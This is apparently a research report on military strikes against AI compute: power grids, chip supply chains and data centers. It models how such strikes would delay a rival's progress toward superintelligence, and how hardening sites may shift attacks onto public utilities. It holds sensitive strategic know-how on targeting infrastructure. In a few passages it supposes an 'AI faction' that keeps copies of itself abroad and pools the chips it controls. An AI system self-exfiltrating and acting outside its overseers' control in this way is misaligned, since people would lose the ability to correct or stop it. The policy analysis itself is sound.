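Attacks made only through computer networks have achieved much less. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Global Rift describes this as part of the first known cyberattacks to switch off a national power grid. Engineers restored supply within hours by operating equipment by hand. Most data centers with working generators would have kept running through that outage.

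### Ukrainian strikes on Russian energy

Ukraine has attacked Russia's energy supplies too. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *New analysis reveals scale of Ukrainian attacks on Russian industrial capacity* (2026) counted about 3,400 strikes on Russian industrial targets between the start of the war and May 2026, using reports from more than 700 Telegram channels. More than 650 hit power lines, another 350 hit substations and power plants, and about 700 hit oil and gas facilities.

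That makes roughly 1,000 strikes on the Russian grid in more than four years. Ukraine's ministry counted about as many on Ukraine's energy sector in less than three months. The two counts use different methods, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause. Russia's grid is also far bigger, so each strike removes a smaller share of the supply.

The economic effect is hard to calculate. Russia's economy shrank by 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026, and its central bank blamed the slow recovery partly on production capacity that was temporarily out of use. In November, President Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian strikes had disabled more than half of Russia's oil refining capacity.

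Even a loss that large might not leave the Russian army short of fuel. Russia normally exports much of the diesel it makes, so it can stop exports and ration drivers' fuel before cutting the army's supply. Germany had no such surplus in 1944. Attacks on oil are therefore not always more effective than attacks on electricity. Whether either kind of attack stops the intended user depends on how much of the supply goes to others whom the government is willing to cut off first.

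### Is compute more like an army or a factory?

Griffith gives three reasons why grid failures hardly affect armies. Armies use very little electricity (about 1% of the US total), they get priority for whatever power is left, and they have their own generators. Of these, only priority could apply fully to a large AI campus.

A 1,240-megawatt campus needs more than ten times the 115 megawatts of generating capacity that North Vietnam had before the bombing of December 1972. Portable generators could keep ministries and radar stations running, but would make little difference to a campus of that size.

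Giving one user priority also means deeper power cuts for everyone else, and the cuts grow with that user's share of demand. If supply falls by half and the operator fully protects a user with a share *c* of total demand, the others lose 0.5 / (1 − *c*) of their power. Protecting an army that uses 1% raises their loss from 50% to 50.5%. Protecting compute that uses 26%, as data centers of all kinds did in Virginia in 2023, would raise it to 68%. A government might accept that for a few days, but over a whole winter it would have to justify running data centers to people whose homes were cold.

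AI data centers resemble steelworks in needing a lot of power. Griffith thinks the only sound reason to attack a national grid is to reduce war production, and only in a long war against a self-sufficient country. Some evidence suggests that such attacks can lower factory output. Steel output in the Ruhr fell by 80% in the second half of 1944, mainly because bombing had damaged the mills' utilities and transport. Output at the Ford truck plant in Cologne also dropped sharply in that period, after the Allies bombed its power supply and parts suppliers but not the plant itself.

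Griffith's condition about outside help may be the hardest for an attacker to meet. North Korea and North Vietnam made up for lost production with imports, and a developer that loses power at home can try to rent chips abroad. It might get only part of what it needs, because there is little spare AI capacity. An AI faction might already have copies of itself abroad.

If the rival's compute is concentrated in one place and its government is determined to keep it running, even an attacker who cared only about shutting it down would have reason to damage the site's own connection rather than the public's supply.

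## Does cutting off new chips deny more compute than destroying installed ones?

A data center can go longer without new chips than without any other supply. But AI compute has grown so fast that within a year or two, cutting off new chips can deny a rival more compute than an attacker could have destroyed on the first day.

### Stock and flow

Suppose a rival's stock of compute, S, doubles every d months. After t months it should reach S × 2<sup>t/d</sup>, so the rival plans to add S × (2<sup>t/d</sup> − 1) in that time. If an attacker destroys a fraction f of the stock at the start and building continues as planned, the stock after t months is

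S(1 − f) + S(2<sup>t/d</sup> − 1) = S(2<sup>t/d</sup> − f)

This equals S again when 2<sup>t/d</sup> = 1 + f, so the rival is back at its old level after

**t = d × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + f)**

With a doubling time of 10 months, a little slower than the recent pace, a rival that loses 20% of its compute regains its old level in less than three months. A rival that loses 90% needs about nine months, and even one that loses every chip needs only 10.

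By then the rival would have had more chips without the attack, so it is still behind schedule. After t months it lags its original plan by −d × log<sub>2</sub>(1 − f × 2<sup>−t/d</sup>) months. For a 90% loss, the lag is about seven months at one year, less than three months at two years and about one month at three years. It shrinks because the number of destroyed chips stays the same while the planned stock keeps doubling.

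Each month without deliveries sets the rival's growth back a month, and the rival stays that far behind if the factories resume at the rate at which they stopped. Just over nine months without deliveries denies it as many chips as destroying 90% of its stock. A blockade that leaves the factories working does less lasting damage, because chips can pile up in storage and reach the rival once the blockade ends.

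Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Those shipments equal about 13% of the worldwide total of a little over 15 million reported in January in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

All of this depends on the stock of AI compute growing fast. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the stock doubled every 24 months, recovering from a 90% loss would take 22 months. Recovery also depends on the rival's own growth, which may differ from the world's. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A country that already has trouble buying chips would take longer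 to replace the ones it lost.

### A simulation of strikes on compute

A 2026 simulation estimates how far strikes on compute would set back American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The delay depends on software as well as hardware, so the simulation measures progress in effective compute, where an algorithm that halves the computing a task needs counts as doubling the hardware.

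The simulation estimates how long a strike would delay reaching a target amount of effective compute. It takes a forecast of global compute, gives each country a share (9% for China by the time of the strike) and divides that share among large and small clusters. A model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then estimates how quickly that compute would produce better algorithms. The delay is the difference between the dates when the target is reached with and without the destroyed compute.

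| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50% to 90% of current compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain only | Leading chip and packaging factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long |
| Medium | Both at once | Similar peak, but later attacks remain useful |
| Maximal | Both, plus 90% of new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

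The first row agrees with the derivation above, since new chips soon outnumber the ones lost. In the second row, the attack cuts future production by more than 90% for years. "Peak delay" is the longest delay an attack on any date could cause, and for the supply chain, an early attack causes the longest delay.

In the stock-and-flow model, an attacker who stops deliveries 24 months before the rival planned to finish leaves it with 19% of the compute it expected to have at the end. Three months before the finish, the rival already has 81%. By the time a government has clear evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, most of the necessary chips are already running. The medium scenario stays useful for longer because the attacker also destroys installed chips, which makes the rival depend on new ones again.

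In the simulation, attacks delayed superintelligence by roughly one to five years. When the attack came in the final year, the delay never exceeded three years, even if the attacker kept destroying new data centers. Achieving these delays would require attacks on several dozen targets, many in a nuclear power's home territory, and one target could contain several data halls. The simulation estimates the delay from successful attacks, but not their likelihood of success or the damage from retaliation.

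### Pooling what is left

The rival's government can offset much of the loss by taking over the surviving chips. In the simulation, the government gives the leading developer 90% of the surviving compute and of any compute built later. The developer then stops serving customers, which is assumed to have used 37% of its compute, and puts all its compute into AI research.

Pooling almost cancelled the delay in the medium scenario. After an attack on the supply chain alone, pooling could leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, which would speed up its project.

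Pooling the compute that survives an attack can leave the leading developer with more than it had before. Suppose it starts with 20% of its country's compute, and the attack destroys a fraction f of the country's total. Pooling then gives it 0.9 × (1 − f) of the original total, which is more than 20% unless the attack destroyed at least 78%. The 20% is an invented figure, but Epoch AI finds that the top AI developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, so a government would have plenty to take.

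Even without an attack, China may concentrate its compute in clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the American ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts this as a response to American export controls.

Pooling takes chips away from everyone else who was using them. A hospital or business could lose an AI service it relied on even if no attacker had touched the data center that ran it. Nine-tenths is probably optimistic for the first few months, because owners might resist and chips spread over many sites are harder to use for one large training run. An AI faction without a government on its side couldn't requisition chips, so it could pool only those it already controlled.

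### Would software and investment keep up?

The estimated delays depend heavily on how fast software improves. One analysis of historical language models attributes a gain of more than ten-thousandfold over ten years to better algorithms, or about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, software would take two and a half years to make up for losing 90% of compute, a tenfold reduction. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold gain in the first year after AI systems take over all AI research at a company. If that gain came at a steady pace, it would make up for the same loss in two months.

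The attack would change both rates, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Some advances also help only at large scale. According to Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models, while some other improvements that depend on scale did little for small models or even made them worse. A developer left with a tenth of its chips would find fewer advances of this kind and benefit less from them.

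Other work supports both sides. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the claim that training efficiency improves exponentially, partly because each round of optimization for a particular setup can yield only limited gains. If that is right, destroying chips would cause a longer delay than the simulation suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that some advances don't depend on big clusters in specific places, so sabotage would hardly stop them. The three-year ceiling assumes that AI greatly speeds up its own development, and without that assumption there would be less reason to expect a ceiling.

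The second assumption is that companies keep building on their original schedule. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need savings or outside money to keep building at the same pace, and lenders and insurers would be wary of data centers that had just been bombed. The simulation's write-up also predicts that private funding would suffer, and treats the results as a case in which the government makes up the difference.

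If the rival builds only a fraction k of what it had planned, the recovery time is d × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + f/k). Halving construction after a 90% loss would lengthen the recovery from about nine months to 15. An attack that frightened off investors could therefore deny the rival more compute by reducing construction than by destroying chips.

Supplies of chips, power and water also take different lengths of time to expand, as Clancy and Naugle point out. If a rival has unused chips waiting for a grid connection, cutting off deliveries won't limit its compute until those chips are in use.

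### How hard is it to stop production?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, all of them tight since 2023:

- **Logic wafers** carry the circuits that do the calculations.
- **High-bandwidth memory** feeds data to the logic. Samsung and SK Hynix are among its makers.
- **Advanced packaging** joins logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. Today's leading AI chips use a TSMC process for this step.

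A finished chip needs all three, so the scarcest one limits how many chips the industry can make. An attack on any of them could stop production. According to the simulation, there are no more than about ten leading logic and packaging factories worldwide.

Deliveries wouldn't stop the day the chip supply was cut off. Chips spend months in production, and designers hold some finished ones in stock, so Epoch AI corrects for both when it matches components to sales. These chips are a buffer for the whole industry, as backup diesel is for a single site.

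Finished chips are valuable for their weight, so they usually travel by air. Airlines can fly around a closed strait, but they can't easily serve an island under blockade. Many of the bulk materials that chip factories need come by sea, as does much of the fuel for Taiwan's power plants. An attacker could therefore try to stop chip production by cutting off an input instead of hitting a factory.

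The helium shortage of 2026 is a test of that idea. Chip factories use helium for cooling and to keep air out of sensitive steps, and most of it is a by-product of natural gas. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that the Iran war had cut off about 30% of the world's supply by November. No affordable substitute exists. Taiwan was the most exposed major buyer. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. China made the shortage worse on 10 July by temporarily banning helium exports.

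Buyers found other suppliers within months. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to Wang's analysis of customs data (*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). Two weeks later, Wang's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) pointed out that the region had replaced one dependence with another. In October, the US government classed helium as a critical material because of its role in chipmaking (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026).

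The war removed almost a third of the helium supply for eight months, with no visible effect on the supply of AI chips. Broadcom's shipments doubled midway through the shortage, and at the end of October Epoch AI still found new capacity doubling every nine months. Production might have grown even faster with normal helium supplies, and some of the chips shipped by then may have left the factory before the shortage became serious. Helium is a small part of the cost of an AI chip, so chipmakers can probably outbid most other users and would be among the last to go without.

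When the Allies attacked Germany's ball bearing supply, manufacturers also found ways around the loss. To stop chip production, an attacker would probably have to shut down the factories themselves or cut off something they can't buy elsewhere, such as electricity.

### Who else needs the factories?

Civilians depend on some links in the chip supply chain much more than others. The four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Losing packaging plants would therefore mostly affect AI, while losing logic factories would also affect phones, computers and many other products. Helium is also essential for medical imaging (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*), so a worse shortage would affect hospital patients.

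The attacker may depend on the same factories as its rival. According to the simulation, China would damage its own AI development if it attacked the American supply chain, because it relies on Nvidia chips that it imports or smuggles. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing's strategy as keeping access to high-end American chips while it builds up its own industry. Until that industry can replace them, destroying the foreign factories would deprive China of chips it wants.

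Whether the attacker would accept this depends on its goal. If production stops for both sides, each keeps the compute it has and the ratio between them stays the same. That helps a side that was falling behind, or one that only wants to keep everyone's compute below some dangerous level, but it prevents a side that was catching up from closing the gap. An AI faction would face the same choice, since it can't grow without new chips unless its software improves.

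Export controls let a country that controls the chip factories or their equipment refuse to supply one rival and keep buying chips itself. They also leave civilian production running and don't require an attack. Only a few governments have this option, and a rival can weaken the effect by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

### Long and short contests

A halt in chip deliveries has little effect at first. If the rival's compute would otherwise double every 10 months, it loses the equivalent of about one day of its current full compute in the first month, as much as if a power cut took all its sites offline for a day. If the halt lasts a year, the total loss grows to almost seven months of current full compute.

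Destroying installed chips reduces a rival's compute immediately, but the monthly loss then stays constant. The table shows how long a contest must last before a continuous halt in chip deliveries denies the rival more total compute than a single attack on its installed chips. The last column assumes that chips already in production keep arriving for four months, which is an invented figure.

| Share of chips destroyed | Halt works at once | Halt works after four months |
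|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 11 months | 15 months |
| 90% | 17 months | 20 months |

An attacker who expects a contest of several years would do better to target chip supply, as long as it can keep the supply cut off. Targeting chip supply is almost no use to an attacker with only weeks or months, who would have to choose between the data halls and their power. That attacker would hit the halls, or equipment that serves only them, if backup power and priority on the grid would keep the site running through an outage. It would cut the power if the site had little backup and a short interruption was enough.

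A planned attack on chip supply is also hard to time, because it does the most damage years before a rival's project is finished, when few governments would risk a war over AI. Chip supply could still be halted that early for other reasons. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China might well escalate over Taiwan before its leaders take advanced AI seriously. The largest loss of future compute would then be a side effect of a war that wasn't about AI.

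## Does protecting data centers move the danger to the public?

The strikes of 2026 have led governments to look for ways to make data centers harder to hit. The United Arab Emirates is considering putting some underground. So is Russia, which also wants to camouflage them, according to Cawley's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026). An attacker may then switch to a less protected target, which is called target substitution. If the new target is a substation that serves both the data center and a town, protecting the data center has made the town less safe.

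### Metal detectors and fortified embassies

The best evidence on target substitution comes from terrorism. In January 1973, airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing metal detectors. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data on international attacks from 1968 to 1988 to estimate the effects of metal detectors and five other policies. Its statistical method tracks several types of attack at once, so it can detect when a fall in one type comes with a rise in another.

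Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Fortifying embassies led to fewer barricade missions in the long run but more assassinations.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews research on crime prevention, reports that airport security prevented an average of about six hijackings per time period across five studies. But the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks, such as kidnappings. If that is right, airport security changed the type of attack terrorists chose but did not reduce the number of attacks.

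Protecting some targets may have raised the human cost of terrorism. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) note in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. When US embassies tightened their security, terrorists attacked diplomats outside the grounds instead. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of buildings may have meant fewer incidents but a greater human cost.

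However, metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats, which suggests that making one kind of attack harder can make another kind rarer instead of pushing attackers toward it.

Attackers would probably switch from data centers to public supplies less readily than from hijacking to kidnapping. Kidnapping can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity, just as hijacking can. But a blackout denies a rival compute only if it takes the chips offline, and backup power or priority on the grid will often prevent that. The analogy fits better when the attacker wants to frighten the public or punish a government, because a blackout can do that even if the data center keeps running.

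The terrorist groups in these studies also had few resources, so they had to choose between targets. A state can attack data centers and the power grid in the same month, as Russia did in Ukraine, so protecting one may not change what the state does to the other.

Attackers can also learn to defeat a protection instead of avoiding it. Hijackers later got past metal detectors with plastic guns, and some threatened to set themselves on fire with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid.

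### Can a data center be too secure?

Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, describes a model in which a defender divides its resources among several sites and an attacker then picks one. The attacker gains a<sub>i</sub> from a successful attack on site i, which has a probability p<sub>i</sub>, so it chooses the site where

a<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>i</sub>

is highest. Protecting a site lowers its p and makes an attack on the others more likely. The defender may value the sites differently from the attacker and doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants.

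A site can be "too secure" if protecting it diverts an attacker to a supply shared with the public. In the invented example that compared a data hall with a shared supply, the attacker switched to the supply once the chance of a successful attack on the hall fell below about 15%. If the owner reduces that chance from 15% to 5% at no cost, the owner's expected downtime falls from 45 days to about 9, because a successful attack on the supply stops the hall for only 11 days. But the town now has an 80% chance of losing its supply for 14 days, whereas it would have kept the supply if the attacker had hit the hall.

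A government responsible for both would stop at 15% if the outage would cost the country more than about a fifth as much as losing the hall, while the owner would go on to 5%. Bier finds that separate owners generally spend more on protection than a single defender would, because some of that protection only moves the risk to someone else. In one of Bier's examples, a costly technology makes buildings of more than 100 stories invulnerable. If attackers switch to 99-story buildings, the technology is worth a lot to the owners of the tallest buildings but very little to the public.

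This assumes that the attacker will always attack something. Bier also considers an attacker with an opportunity cost, K, which includes the expected retaliation. This attacker attacks only if a<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>i</sub> is greater than K at the best available site, so hardening can prevent an attack altogether.

In the invented example, the ordinary hall scores 3.0, the town's supply 0.88 and the hardened hall 0.3. If the attacker needs a score of at least 1, hardening the hall leaves neither target worth attacking. If 0.5 is enough, hardening moves the attack to the town's supply, unless the site also has reserves that outlast the repairs. Nobody knows what minimum score a real attacker would need, so it is safer to protect the hall and lengthen its reserves at the same time than to protect the hall first.

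Powell (2009) reaches a similar rule in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*. In that model, the defender does best by making the attacker's best option as poor as possible. In the example, this means hardening the hall only until it is no better a target than the supply. More money spent on the hall alone is wasted, because the attacker's best option stays at 0.88.

Neither rule is easy to apply. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain*, points out that the formal version of Bier's model leaves out the attacker's level of effort. A state may respond to a hardened data hall by firing more missiles at it. Bier's attacker also chooses only one site, so the model describes a single attack better than a long campaign.

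### The UAE's new plan

In September 2026, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus because of the Iran war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The story drew on six people familiar with the matter, four of whom expected a network of data centers across the country instead of the single ten-square-mile campus.

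The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, should go ahead at the original site with some protection against air attack. Officials are considering underground halls for the rest, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes electronic jamming and interceptors for drones and missiles, and will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

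Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to completion or how it would affect costs. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

Concrete, burial and air defense make data center halls harder to hit, which gives an attacker a reason to look elsewhere. The next target may be the data center's own surface equipment, which even an underground hall needs to take in electricity and release heat. If that equipment serves only the data center and is easier to hit than the public grid, an attacker who switches to it will leave the public's power alone. Protecting this equipment as well as the hall makes the shared grid a relatively more attractive target.

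Air defenses can also protect a data center's neighbors, but only if they add to existing defenses. A government that moves interceptors from a city to a data center shifts some of the danger directly to the city's residents.

**Dispersal** can shift an attacker toward either the data centers or their supplies. Suppose the owner of the invented hall divides it into ten equal sites, and attacking each one costs as much as attacking the original. Each site then scores 0.3, the same as the hardened hall. If all ten share one supply, attacking that supply still scores 0.88 and becomes the best option. Dividing the hall into four sites would be enough to make the shared supply the better target. But if each of the ten sites has its own supply, attacking one supply scores only 0.088, so the attacker does better to attack a site.

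The safety of the Emirati public therefore depends partly on whether the new sites have separate power and water supplies. Spreading compute across ten data centers protects it against missiles, but if a single blackout can shut down all ten, an attacker has more to gain from causing one.

**Backup power and cooling** have the opposite effect to concrete, because an attacker gains nothing by cutting off a shared supply if the sites can keep running until it is repaired. Long reserves are hard to provide at this scale. If the project's full load is 5 gigawatts, diesel generators would burn around 30 million liters a day to meet it. Running a fifth of the load for ten days would take 60 million liters, spread over all the sites. That would keep the most important systems going, but an attacker could still take most of the compute offline for a while.

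The reported plan includes some measures that could move danger to the public and others that could reduce it. The main risk to the public is that the data halls will be reinforced with concrete before the sites have enough backup. The UAE is also protecting infrastructure other than AI. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Dubai's new airport may have underground parts. Strengthening public infrastructure at the same time as data centers leaves attackers fewer easy targets to switch to.

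### Who pays and who is safer?

| Measure | Who usually pays | Who is safer | Where the remaining risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete and burial | The owner and its customers | Staff and users of the data center | Equipment outside the hall, then shared supplies |
| Dispersal | The owner | Users of the compute | People near the new sites, and anyone on a supply that all the sites share |
| Longer buffers | The owner | The data center and everyone on its supplies | The data hall |
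| Dedicated power | The owner | Other customers of the grid | The new plant, and shared gas and water |
| Spare transformers | Electricity customers or large users | Everyone on the grid | Equipment that has no spare |
| Shielded substations | Electricity customers or large users | Customers of those substations | Other substations and the lines between them |
| Cutting compute first | The owner | Households and hospitals | Data centers without enough backup |

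The cost of physically protecting data centers is still mostly guesswork. In October, Russia's digital ministry circulated advice on protecting them from drones. EconoTimes' *Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports an industry estimate that protection could raise the price of services by about 10%. Customers would then pay for most of the protection, but burying a large AI campus would cost far more.

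Longer buffers, such as larger fuel reserves, are an unusual defense because the owner pays for something that also protects its neighbors. They protect the neighbors only if the attacker knows about them. An attacker who underestimates a site's fuel reserves may black out a town without shutting down the data center. Bier finds that a defender usually does better when the attacker can see its defenses, although secrecy has advantages when a defender can afford to protect only a few of many similar targets. A company could publish the number of days its site can run without revealing where it keeps the fuel.

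When damage takes a long time to repair, a spare transformer can shorten an outage more than extra fuel can. At a site with three days of fuel, a spare installed within two weeks could cut an outage from about 900 days to 11. A fourth day of fuel would cut it by only one day.

A spare transformer can also replace a destroyed one at any substation that uses the same type, whereas a wall protects only one substation. This matters because a national grid has very many substations, and Bier calls defending large numbers of individual assets "a hopeless task." Shielding makes more sense for the few substations whose loss would be hardest to work around.

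Ten spare transformers would cost $35 million at $3.5 million each, the value quoted for transformers hit in Ukraine. That is about 0.1% of the cost of the UAE's first phase, although the largest transformers may cost more. The factory backlog is a bigger obstacle than the price. A company that buys spares for its own use lengthens the wait for utilities, so the public benefits only if utilities can use those spares in an emergency.

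A dedicated power plant keeps an attack on a data center's electricity from cutting power to the nearest town, but homes often share the plant's gas supply further upstream. Many power plants also need cooling water, so generating power on campus can add to demand on the local water system. An attacker could then gain more by attacking the gas or water supply than when the data center used the grid. A dedicated plant removes the shared target only if it can keep running without those supplies, for example on stored fuel.

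**Cutting compute first** protects the public in a shortage but may make an attack on the grid more tempting. In the earlier example of a region that uses 10 gigawatts, an attacker could take half the compute offline by removing one nineteenth as much supply if data centers lost power first instead of last. The attack would be much less harmful but also much easier. Combining the rule with a long buffer would solve this, because the data centers would keep running until their own fuel ran out.

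### More sites, more neighbors

Dispersal also puts more people near a target. A square campus of ten square miles has about 24 square kilometers of surrounding land within a kilometer of its fence. Splitting it into ten equal squares, spaced well apart, raises the total to about 96. This makes little difference in empty desert, but near towns it could expose four times as many people to stray drones and fires. Each site would, however, be a less valuable target than the whole campus.

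Bier observes that a small water system may be safe simply because there are so many that an attack on any particular one is unlikely. A large data center can remove that protection by making a small town's water system or substation worth attacking.

Moving data centers farther from an enemy protects them only while they stay out of range. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Russia had 181 data centers in February 2026, and that much of the country's capacity is around Moscow and St. Petersburg. Some companies considered moving data east of the Urals as early as 2023, but Ukraine has greatly expanded its long-range drone operations since then.

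Ukraine went further and moved critical government and banking work abroad in 2022. The Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) considers Russia more exposed than Ukraine, because sanctions and Russia's own policies have concentrated its critical computing at home. However, UNIDIR warns that a country at war might feel compelled to strike data centers in neutral countries if its enemy's armed forces relied on them. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that terrorists have likewise moved attacks to less protected countries.

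### Proposals for protection

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the problem to data centers' size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. It argues that governments and companies can still reduce the risk, but doubts that any cloud company in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that the disruption won't happen again. It also notes that insurance there has become more expensive.

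Insurance could help keep attacks from shifting to other targets, as well as cover losses. Bier argues that an insurer has more reason than a single building owner to care whether a protection prevents an attack or only moves it, because the insurer covers a wider range of potential victims. An insurer that covered both data centers and utilities might offer a discount for longer buffers but not for concrete. This incentive would be weaker if the insurer's policies excluded acts of war.

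UNIDIR asks whether states' duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control requires a strict physical separation between military and civilian data centers. Separation would remove one reason to strike a site that runs a country's banks, and the UAE's idea of placing military data inside mountains would partly achieve it. Armed forces would bear most of the cost, because they would lose some of the savings from renting space in commercial clouds. Separation would do less to protect the public from an attacker who wanted to stop a civilian AI project, since the project's chips would still be in civilian data centers.

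UNIDIR also wants governments and companies to agree on who is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks. It suggests that technology companies that supply armed forces should adopt risk assessments like those large defense contractors may already have. It gives no cost estimates.

The most detailed program comes from American Security Project, a Washington think tank. It calls for investing at least $500 billion more in AI compute by 2030 than currently projected, plus $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses. Work could move to the extra compute after an attack. The $2 billion would have to cover the whole United States and is a fifteenth of the cost of the UAE's first phase, so it could pay for guards, monitoring and better software security but not for burying many large sites.

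The extra data centers would also need electricity, which is already short in some places. In December 2025 the eastern US grid operator PJM fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserve it needed for 2027 and 2028. Data centers accounted for about 97% of projected growth in demand. The American Security Project wants faster permits for power projects, but if the data centers start running before those projects do, an attacker would need to do less damage to cause a blackout. Spare compute also helps only if it stays unused, and companies short of chips will be tempted to use it.

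Its proposal for a permanent body to coordinate water, energy, communications and data centers addresses substitution more directly. US agencies deal with these sectors separately. The new body would map how they depend on one another and run joint exercises, so it could notice when stronger protection at a data center left the local utility as the easiest target. Most water systems that serve large groups of data centers are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff. Helping them would protect residents as well as compute. The maps would also need protection, since they would be just as useful to an attacker.

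American Security Project also wants the government to make AI data centers the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector. This would give one agency responsibility for them and allow common security standards and incident reporting. But critical status can also bring privileges that harm the public. According to the Atlantic Council (2026), giving cloud systems this status in Ukraine would secure them priority in air defense and a guaranteed energy supply. If supplies are short, others must go without. A government could avoid much of this harm by granting the status only to sites that keep their own reserves and agree to disconnect from the grid first in a shortage.

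## What would hold an attacker back, and would it hold back an AI system?

Fear of the consequences may keep an attacker from attacking a target it could easily hit. Some of these fears deter attacks on the public's power supply, but others make it a more attractive target.

### Retaliation in kind

Russia bombed Ukrainian data centers even though Ukraine could strike back, and Ukraine's attacks on Yandex followed within weeks. Agreements to spare energy sites haven't lasted either. In March 2025 the two countries accepted a 30-day pause in strikes on energy, and each soon accused the other of breaking it. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump announced a new agreement, a day after criticizing Ukraine for hitting Russian refineries, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Says Russia, Ukraine Agree To Halt Strikes On Energy Targets*. Meduza's *Trump claims Moscow and Kyiv agreed to an energy ceasefire*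 (2026) reports that President Zelenskyy offered to stop only if Ukraine's partners secured a "genuine" Russian commitment to do the same.

Trump again announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October. Within a day, Ukraine said Russia had struck a power plant and other energy sites, as CBS News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy says it's "increasingly evident that Russia is unwilling to accept an energy ceasefire"* reports. The Kremlin said talks were still going on, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Accuses Russia of Breaking Energy Ceasefire as Kremlin Says Talks Ongoing* (2026). h.ua's *Зеленський заявив, що Україна дві доби не атакувала російську енергетику* (2026) reports that on 13 October Zelenskyy said Ukraine had held its fire for two days while Russia attacked in 19 regions, and that Trump blamed both sides. Russia attacked Ukraine's energy sites again that night. The ceasefire therefore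 lasted two days at most, and it may never have begun, since Zelenskyy had heard no confirmation that Russia agreed to it.

The terms may also have favored Russia. h.ua cites an Axios report that the ceasefire covered only refineries. Russia has a large network of them, while Ukraine has one working refinery, which is damaged. Ukraine would have given up its campaign against Russian refineries to protect that one plant.

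Atalan (2026) argues in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* that a truce can hold only with a narrow list of protected targets, independent satellite checks and graduated responses to violations. The list could include the substations and gas lines that data centers share with the public. Violations would be easy to notice because satellites can detect a city losing power, but it could sometimes be hard to tell an attack from an accident.

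How long the two sides expect to keep fighting also matters. Suppose one side gains g by breaking a truce, and the other then strikes back in every later round, which costs the first side ℓ per round. If the conflict continues after each round with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ). Breaking the truce doesn't pay as long as

g < ℓ × δ / (1 − δ)

If g is worth three rounds of losses, the truce holds at δ = 0.9, when each side expects nine more rounds, but fails at δ = 0.5, when each expects only one. A state that believes its rival is weeks away from superintelligence may expect very few more rounds, because the winner could end the contest. Fear of retaliation in kind would then be weakest when MAIM predicts states will attack.

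### Escalation to a wider war

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states would carry out the sabotage that MAIM relies on. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks four: a clear red line, visible warning, certain attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate would survive an attack, whether sabotage would succeed, and whether states could keep control of their own AI systems.

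They think the biggest problem is that a state can deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

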